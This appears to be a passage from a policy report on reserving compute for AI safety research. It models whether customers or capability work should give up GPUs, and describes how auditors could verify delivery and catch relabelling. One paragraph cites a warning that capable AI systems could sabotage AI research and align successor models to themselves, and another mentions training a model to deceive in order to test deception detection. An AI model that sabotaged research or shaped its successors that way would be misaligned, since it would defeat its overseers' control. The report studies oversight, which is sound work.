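| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it frees at the end | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
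| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

### The 63.5 percent threshold

Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much customers gain when the path ends. If they can use everything that capability research frees, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent and the value of their services rises by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can't use more than their original 45 percent, the value rises by only 13 percent, and they lose little from a delay beyond the wait for better models.

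Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute when the jump is 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent after the path ends. Customers should give up the compute if they could use more than that share, and capability research should give up some too if customers could use less.

Anthropic has said that demand has exceeded its capacity, so customers could probably use a large share of the freed compute. It has also warned that some infrastructure may suit new uses poorly, which could limit that share, since a data centre built for training may be bad at serving customers. Gan finds that customers should still be the ones to give up compute even if they take up to two years to absorb what is freed, because finishing a month earlier brings every later step of the transfer forward by a month.

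The size of the reservation also matters, because each GPU taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services and keep only 22 percent of the compute, taking more GPUs from capability research does less harm than taking them from customers, whatever customers could use later. With capability research still at 50 percent, safety would then have 28 percent. The AI Futures Project's example of 25 percent for safety is just below that point.

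### When capability research holds more than 64 percent

The larger the share of its compute a lab uses for capability research, the less time it loses by giving up a little of that research. In the model, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the path by about 0.056/x months, where x is the research share. The delay is 0.11 months if x is 50 percent and 0.09 months if x is 65 percent. A lab with a larger research share also has less compute for customers, so they lose more from each GPU it takes from them.

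Both effects raise the threshold. When capability research holds more than 64 percent of compute, the threshold exceeds 95 percent, the most customers could receive while safety research keeps its 5 percent. Capability research should then give up the compute even if customers could use every GPU it frees. When capability research holds less than 42 percent, customers should give up the compute even if they could use none of what is freed.

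Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic should free up extra compute for safety by slowing capability work. In 2025 the figure was at least 62 percent, just under the 64 percent threshold.

The 2026 figure of 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety work, and Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64 percent. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate of the cost of free users leaves 66 percent. If safety work uses 6 percent of that, 62 percent remains for capability research and internal use together. The true figure could be higher, since 73 percent is a lower bound. Anthropic's research share is therefore close to 64 percent, but its accounts don't show whether it is above or below.

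Gan's other argument doesn't depend on the exact share. Anthropic could sell its research compute to customers but keeps it, so it must value that compute above the revenue it would bring. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, and the company doesn't bear the whole risk of catastrophe. A regulator who counted the whole risk would cut research before rationing customers further. This is plausible, but research also leads to better services later, so the company's preference for research doesn't prove that it does too much.

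Epoch AI's estimates would put OpenAI on the research side of the line in 2024, when about three quarters of its compute spending went to research and development, and on the customer side in 2025, when about half did. A four-year promise that names a single source of compute could therefore be out of date within a year. To follow Gan's rule, the promise would need to have the lab review the source each year without changing the safety share.

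### How steeply the value of services falls off

The square root in the value of services is an assumption, and it affects the answer more than almost anything else in the model. Gan tried other exponents.

| Exponent on services | Gain from doubling customers' compute | Threshold | Who pays if customers can use all the freed compute | Who pays if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 239.9% | capability research | capability research |
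| 0.5 (main case) | 41% | 63.5% | customers | capability research |
| 0.75 | 68% | 42.9% | customers | customers |
| 1 | 100% | 36.5% | customers | customers |

When compute has diminishing returns, each GPU taken from a group does more harm than the one before. A threshold above 100 percent means capability research should give up the compute in every case.

The best available evidence on the exponent favours taking the compute from capability research. If customers pay what the last unit of service is worth to them, an exponent of η implies a price elasticity of 1 / (1 − η). A square root would require an elasticity of 2, but estimates for token demand are just above 1, which puts the exponent near zero. If total demand is even less elastic, as Demirer and colleagues believe, the value of each extra unit of service falls off even faster. These are short-run estimates, but they fit a square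 root poorly and weaken the case for taking the compute from customers.

Choosing the wrong source raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly in the main case. Suppose customers can use none of the freed compute and the lab takes all its safety compute from them anyway, at a constant rate. The probability is then 57.7 percent, compared with 54.8 percent under the best constant split. If the lab also times its safety compute well, the difference shrinks to less than one percentage point. With an exponent of 0.25, the difference grows to 13 points.

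### If safety research achieves little

The case for taking compute from capability research assumes that safety researchers use the extra time well. Below about 16 percent of the assumed productivity, a slower pace adds more danger through longer exposure than it removes through learning. At a tenth of that productivity, the threshold falls to 38.2 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if they can't use any freed compute.

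Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings examines the extreme case, in which safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, a rule that gave safety research 25 percent of compute and capability research only 7.7 percent would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the model, because the lab would spend an extra year with dangerous models. Taking compute only from customers would deprive them of services without changing the risk.

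The answer also depends on how strongly the pace of capability research responds to compute. The main case uses an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity is below 0.31, capability research should give up the compute, however much customers can use, and if it is above 0.85, customers should give it up. Other changes have little effect. Paths lasting from 9 to 36 months keep the threshold between 60 and 64 percent, and changing the 75 percent starting risk doesn't move it.

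### Why early safety compute does more

In the main case, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. The table compares policies that take all the extra compute from customers and leave capability research at 50 percent. Customers lose the same 11.5 percent of services under every policy except full speed.

| Policy | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
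| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | more than a third at first, falling to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |

The earlier researchers learn something, the more of the danger it can protect against. In the model, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so whatever researchers learn in the first year is ready to use before most of the danger arrives.

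Customers also lose less if safety research gets its compute early. The cluster grows eightfold in 18 months and the models get better, so a given share of compute provides about 8.5 times as much service value at the end as at the start. Giving safety research a quarter of the cluster at the start therefore takes less service value from customers than giving it a tenth at the end.

The comparison depends on Gan's odd assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute instead of its number of GPUs. Safety researchers with a quarter of 10,000 GPUs therefore learn as much in a month as they would with a quarter of 40,000. Under the two-stage policy, they use about 5 percent fewer GPU-hours than with a constant share, yet learn more. If learning grew with the square root of their actual compute, the growth of the cluster would no longer favour using compute for safety early, but the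 concentration of danger at the end and the improvement in customers' services still would.

The pattern is the same when the starting risk is lower. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the twelve-stage policy reduces it to 13.8 percent.

### When later compute does more

Safety research may become more productive as models improve, because researchers could study the models that matter most and use them as assistants. Gan derives how fast this has to happen before safety's share should rise relative to customers' share. Productivity must grow faster each month than

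λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2) × dF/dt.

The first term, the current hazard divided by all the hazard still ahead (A), measures how quickly the danger that new knowledge could prevent is running out. G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate, and the last term reflects the improvement in model quality. G/2 − r alone is 5.5 percent a month, and the condition could not hold at any date unless productivity more than tripled over the path.

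In his main case, Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive than before. He gives no evidence for this difference, which favours using compute for safety research early. But even if safety research also became ten times as productive, its productivity would rise by less than 3 percent a month at first, because capability grows slowly then. Safety research would still be the better use of compute in the first few months.

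The AI Futures Project argues that time is worth more late in AI development than early on, because the risk of going too fast is higher by then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the delay they cause comes while capability is still low.

The companion paper tests this with a 12-month pause, during which capability research stops and its compute goes to safety research. The lab then resumes the planned path a year late.

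| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works on the final models | Best month to start | Probability after pausing at once | Probability after pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| tripled | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| tripled | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps only if later research is more productive and early findings also go out of date. Both could easily be true. A method for inspecting today's models might fail on a new design, and Gan reports that Amodei thinks current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Nobody has measured how much either effect changes risk. In this test, waiting nine months gains about three points, compared with 45 for pausing at once.

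Labs also have practical reasons not to leave all their safety compute until later. The AI Futures Project warns that more capable systems could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves, so the models most able to help with safety research may be the least trustworthy. A lab that expects to switch its compute to safety later will probably still have a rival a few months behind it then, so it will have the same reason to keep advancing capability.

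The project also suggests starting a mandatory safety share at about 5 percent and raising it towards 25 percent, the opposite of Gan's schedule. The gradual increase would give auditors time to learn whether companies are using the compute for safety. That is a good reason for a new law to start low, but a lab that already has safety researchers ready to use more GPUs doesn't need to.

For the example lab, these arguments support keeping the 15 percent in the model clause and adding more in the first year if researchers can use it. A constant share gives them more GPUs as the cluster grows. Cutting the share to 5 percent after a year, as in Gan's two-stage policy, would leave them short of compute if stronger models did make their work more productive.

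### A ceiling on monthly risk

A regulator could cap existential risk directly instead of setting shares of compute. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1 percent per company per month. The companion paper combines such a limit, at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, with the 12-month deadline.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within the permitted delay.

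Gan's proposed policy puts all compute into safety research first and then repeats the original development path. The repeat takes a smaller share of compute because the total has grown. If the example lab waits a year, its 10,000 GPUs become 40,000. Capability research can then follow its old timetable with the same 5,000 GPUs, which are now only 12.5 percent of the total, and safety research gets the other 87.5 percent. This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

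However, customers get nothing for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version that takes less from customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and leaves the same 8 percent risk. Customers lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, about 11 times what they lose under the 11.5 percent budget, which looks larger only because it covers 18 months. The comparison shows how much of the danger remains in this model under a 15 percent reservation. But a real lab could hardly survive more than seven months without serving a customer, and the model doesn't account for the lost revenue.

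### Revenue, new chips and other labs

Gan's model leaves out revenue, which also affects the choice between customers and capability research. It measures services by an index of their value, with no prices, and the stock of chips grows at the same rate under every policy. But a lab that takes 1,000 GPUs from customers earns less and may buy fewer chips the next year, which would reduce compute for safety research too. A lab that takes them from capability research keeps that revenue for now and could use it to buy replacements, so capability research might slow less than the model predicts. Both effects make taking compute from capability research better for the lab's finances, but the second is a drawback for anyone who wants training to slow down.

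The allocation paper also models regulation of only one lab, with the deadline standing in for its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis to competing labs. Each lab gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative calculation, three labs complete the path in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule on their research shares. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule.

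This weakens the case for one lab acting alone to take compute from capability research. Slowing down helps by giving safety knowledge more time to grow before dangerous models exist, and a rival that keeps its pace removes much of that time. Taking compute from customers depends less on what rivals do, because it adds safety knowledge without relying on delay. If every lab had to follow the rule, capability research would be a better source, although a delay of 51 months would far exceed the year that the AI Futures Project thinks a leading country could accept.

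No rule determines whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety research. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and independent audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside compute for safety research or address which of the two should provide it.

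## Checking that the reservation is delivered

At the end of a quarter, the example lab could truthfully tell its board that safety researchers had received every GPU-hour they asked for, even if their largest jobs had waited eight hours every morning. To detect these delays, a checker needs records of when researchers asked for GPUs and when they got them. The checker also needs to know whether the jobs the lab counts as safety research really are safety research.

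### The records for one quarter

The scheduler can log most of what a checker needs. Over a 90-day quarter, the example lab should keep four totals.

- **Promised:** 1,500 GPUs for 2,160 hours, or 3.24 million GPU-hours.
- **Requested:** the GPU-hours that safety jobs within the 1,500 limit asked for. Safety researchers need an average of 1,100 GPUs, so this is about 2.38 million.
- **Granted:** the GPU-hours that safety jobs held.
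- **Used:** the GPU-hours in which those GPUs were calculating. If jobs leave their GPUs idle 5 percent of the time, this is about 2.26 million.

Researchers requested 864,000 fewer GPU-hours than the lab promised. The lab can lend out those unrequested hours without breaking its promise. It breaks the promise if it grants researchers less than they requested, or grants it late.

Suppose that every weekday at 9:00, safety researchers submit a ten-hour experiment that needs 570 GPUs, which capability jobs have borrowed overnight. The table compares a lab that evicts those jobs promptly with one that lets them run until 17:00.

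| Record for the quarter | Prompt eviction | Borrowers stay until 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours requested | 2.38 million | 2.38 million |
| GPU-hours granted by the end of the quarter | 2.38 million | 2.38 million |
| GPU-hours granted at the time of the request | 2.37 million | 2.08 million |
| Wait for the 570-GPU experiment | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Time to reclaim lent GPUs | 10 minutes | 8 hours |

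Both labs can report that they granted 100 percent of requests, because the delayed experiment still runs, from 17:00 until 3:00. But the researchers running it get their results the next morning instead of the same evening. The second lab withheld 570 GPUs for eight hours on each of 64 weekdays, so under the model clause it owes safety researchers about 292,000 GPU-hours.

Waiting times show the delay, but an average can obscure long waits for large jobs. Suppose safety researchers submit 1,000 jobs in the quarter, of which 936 are small and start at once, while the 64 large ones wait eight hours. The average wait is only 31 minutes and the median is zero. A checker should therefore ask for waits by job size and for the 95th-percentile wait, which here is eight hours.

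The lab should also list waits by team. If safety jobs wait for hours while capability jobs of the same size start within an hour, the scheduler's settings probably favour capability jobs. If every team waits, the cluster is short of GPUs, but the lab still owes safety researchers the ones it promised. If the scheduler reclaims GPUs from borrowers within ten minutes and a safety job still waits for hours, the free GPUs may be too scattered for it to run.

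### Refusals and missing chips

A scheduler has no record of a job that nobody submits. Suppose a manager tells safety researchers to drop an experiment that would have taken 200,000 GPU-hours. Logged requests fall to about 2.18 million GPU-hours, the lab grants all of them, and the report still shows 100 percent delivered. If the report counted the dropped experiment as a request, the figure would be 92 percent.

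Executives reportedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute without going through a scheduler. Scheduler logs would miss such refusals, so the lab needs a separate log that records the number of GPUs and hours requested, the date, the reason and the name of the person who refused. Researchers should enter each request before they discuss it with a manager. Some will still not ask because they expect a refusal, so the checker should also interview researchers in private.

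The promised total can be wrong too. If the lab has 10,000 GPUs, rents another 2,000 and leaves them out of its count, it reports a 15 percent entitlement of 1,500 GPUs instead of 1,800. A checker can check for this by comparing the count with suppliers' invoices. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that companies could get around almost any limit on AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors.

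### Anthropic's 6 percent estimate

The best-known figure for a lab's safety compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for following AI development from outside. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent in the AI-driven part of that research and development. A lab could make its safety share look larger by quoting only the second figure.

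Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its ordinary accounts probably can't confirm the 6 percent figure. An auditor could add up the bills from Google and Amazon, but they don't show whether the compute was used for an interpretability experiment or a test of a new training method.

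Small labelling errors matter a lot when safety is a small share of the total. If Anthropic's labels wrongly put 3 percent of its other research under safety, the true safety share was about 3 percent, half the estimate. The labels could also have missed safety work, which would make the true share higher.

A single week is also a short sample. In the example lab, safety and capability research together use about 5,500 GPUs. Safety researchers use 27 percent of them in a week when they fill their reservation, but only 17 percent in a week when they use 930 GPUs while analysing results.

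Labelling gets harder when AI agents start the jobs. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. No person could label each of their jobs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that the lab log every research job's owner, GPU type, time, code and datasets, with links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs it started in turn. A checker could then trace an agent's experiments back to a project that a person had approved.

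### The incentive to relabel

A capability team gains a lot if its work counts as safety research. Suppose a team that trains models to follow instructions more faithfully labels this work as safety research and runs it on 400 of the 1,500 reserved GPUs. The team no longer has to fear eviction, and the lab can report that safety research used all 1,500 GPUs when safety researchers had only 1,100. At the August 2026 rent of about $3 per GPU-hour, the lab keeps $10.5 million worth of compute a year that it had promised to safety researchers.

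In Gan's model, raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent makes safety knowledge grow 37 percent faster. If relabelling leaves only 11 percent for real safety research, the gain falls to 24 percent. The reservation also does less to slow capability training, because the relabelled project carries on as before.

Dean and Larsen expect labs to misclassify capability work even without deliberate deception. A researcher who needs GPUs will describe a mixed project in whatever terms get it approved. The pressure to misclassify would be stronger under Dean and Larsen's own proposal, which limits capability compute directly. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, so every capability project classified as something else leaves more of that 20 percent for other capability projects.

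### What it costs not to know about spillover

A project honestly labeled as safety research can still contribute to capability training. For example, interpretability researchers may discover why a model fails at long tasks, and a capability team can use the discovery to train a better model. Gan estimates how much is lost by setting compute shares without knowing how common such spillover is.

He has a regulator choose constant shares before anyone knows how safety research works, then compares the result with that of the best constant shares for someone who does know. He repeats this for 13 versions of safety research. In the ten versions without capability spillover, including one where safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. In the three with spillover, the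 increase reaches 5.90 points.

The main loss from not knowing about spillover is a missed chance to move more compute to safety. Gan assumes that, where spillover exists, a safety GPU advances capability one-fifth as much as a capability GPU does. With 14.5 percent of compute in safety and capability research still at 50 percent, the lab then finishes the 18-month path about six days early. Customers get better models sooner, so an informed regulator could give safety a larger share and still stay within the limit on lost services. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover can't risk this, because the larger share would exceed the limit if there were no spillover.

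In the simplest version with spillover, the cautious rule leaves a 58.7 percent probability of catastrophe, barely above the 58.1 percent without spillover. An informed regulator could have lowered the probability to about 53.2 percent.

These figures apply when customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. They also depend on the assumed fifth, which nobody has measured, and on every label being correct, so they exclude any harm from relabelling. They still suggest that an auditor with limited time should spend more of it checking whether capability teams use safety results than estimating how much each safety project achieves.

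### Rules for mixed projects

A lab needs a rule for projects that serve both ends. The table applies four possible rules to the 400-GPU project on following instructions.

| Rule | GPUs counted as safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any capability benefit makes it capability research | 0 | excludes useful safety research, and gives researchers a reason to hide benefits |
| The main purpose decides | 400 or 0, depending on the reviewer | a team can rewrite its proposal |
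| Count an estimated fraction, here half | 200 | nobody can measure the fraction |
| Count it as safety until a capability team uses the results | 400, then 0 | ideas spread without leaving a record |

Dean and Larsen choose the strictest rule and count compute as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if the work also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label too much work as capability research than too little. They want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply the same way.

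That preference makes sense for a limit on capability training, but in a reservation for safety researchers it could exclude much alignment research, which often improves products too. Under the model clause, eligibility depends on the work's main purpose instead. This keeps such research eligible, but the decision depends heavily on who reviews it.

The rule based on later use gives the lab a reason not to adopt safety methods, because it has to return GPU-hours whenever a product team adopts one.

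The example lab could grant access based on each project's main purpose but report two totals, one for all safety projects and one that excludes work with a known capability benefit. If safety projects used an average of 1,100 GPUs, 300 of them for work with such a benefit, the lab would report 1,100 and 800. Readers who want safety research to get compute can look at the first number, and those who want training slowed can look at the second. The lab should label each project before it starts and log any later change to the label.

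Checkers can't read every proposal and don't need to. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. A lab could exploit this by splitting a large experiment into hundreds of small jobs, so checkers should add up compute by project.

For the larger projects, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 400 of the 1,500 reported safety GPUs carry a false label, the chance that 30 independent draws miss all of them is (1,100/1,500)^30, or less than one in 10,000. If only 75 do, the chance is 0.95^30, or 21 percent. Sampling therefore catches large-scale relabelling if the auditor can recognise a false label from the description, which a well-written proposal could prevent.

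### Who could do the checking

**Internal teams** can see the scheduler's logs every day and know which projects are real, but they work for the company whose promise they are checking. The head of safety research, who reports to the board under the model clause, is better placed to check than an operations manager, but has a reason to accept generous labels for their own projects.

**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside the lab. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as compute allocation.

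Redaction can limit what this kind of access makes public. In an earlier arrangement, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them.

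Waiting times and the percentage of requests granted on time reveal much less than research results do, so a lab could agree in advance not to redact them.

**Auditors** could check regular public reports of compute use. Lifland proposes that companies report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that third parties check the figures, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that includes the auditor's unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. They would first put the report in the safety framework that a company publishes under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

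Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust against a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, that is 600 GPUs in the example cluster. An auditor could then easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 66 to 20 percent, but might not be able to tell whether safety research had 1,500 GPUs or 900.

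The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for auditors but sets no compute figure for them to check. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI committed to controls on their models, an internal team to test the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. According to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

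A lab that gave its safety researchers no GPUs could therefore still pass. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards, but a signatory could add the delivery records to its auditor's contract without waiting for the standards.

### What chip makers and cloud providers can see

Companies that make or rent out chips could check some of a lab's figures without relying on its labels. Gan reports that *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) found that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) found that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

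Neither ability distinguishes safety research from capability research. Suppose one team trains a model to deceive people so that it can test methods of detecting deception, and another trains the same model to write better code. Both jobs do the same kind of arithmetic on the same number of GPUs and send similar traffic between servers. They differ in their data and in what the researchers want to learn. Safety evaluations also look like ordinary inference. Someone has to read the code, the data and the proposal to tell such jobs apart, and a lab will hesitate to show these to a supplier, which may also be a competitor, as Google is when it rents chips to Anthropic.

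Suppliers can still catch some false reports. They know how many chips a lab rents, so they can check the total from which the lab calculates its 15 percent. If the lab claims that its 1,500 safety GPUs ran hundreds of small experiments, but the supplier's data show a single 1,500-GPU training run lasting 60 days, the claim is false.

### Checklist for each quarter

| What to check | Evidence | What the example lab should show |
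|---|---|---|
| Size of the promise | chip inventory, compared with suppliers' invoices | 15 percent of all working GPUs, and at least 1,500 |
| Scheduler settings | configuration and a log of every change | a quota of at least 1,500, with eviction of borrowers set to "Any" all quarter |
| Delivery on time | GPUs requested and granted, hour by hour | no shortfall within the quota beyond the ten-minute limit |
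| Waiting | waits by team and job size, including the slowest 5 percent | safety jobs within the quota start within ten minutes |
| Reclaiming | time from each safety request to the release of lent GPUs | ten minutes or less |
| Refusals | refusal log and private interviews with researchers | a name and reason for each, with the GPU-hours counted as missing |
| Usable hardware | GPU models, server locations, CPU cores and storage | the same mix as capability research, with room for the largest planned job |
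| Actual use | GPU-hours held and GPU-hours spent calculating | an explanation for long idle periods, but no cut in the quota |
| Labels | project approvals dated before the first job, and a log of changes | every large job traced to an approved project |
| Mixed projects | a list of safety results that capability teams have used | two totals, with and without those projects |
| Relabelling | about 30 projects that the auditor draws at random by compute | descriptions that an outside expert accepts as safety research |
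| Monitoring | compute used to run monitors on training and products | a separate figure, outside the 15 percent |
| Debts | GPU-hours missing from the previous quarter | full repayment on top of this quarter's amount |
| Independence | the checker's contract and a list of redactions | no redaction of delivery figures, and a direct report to the board |
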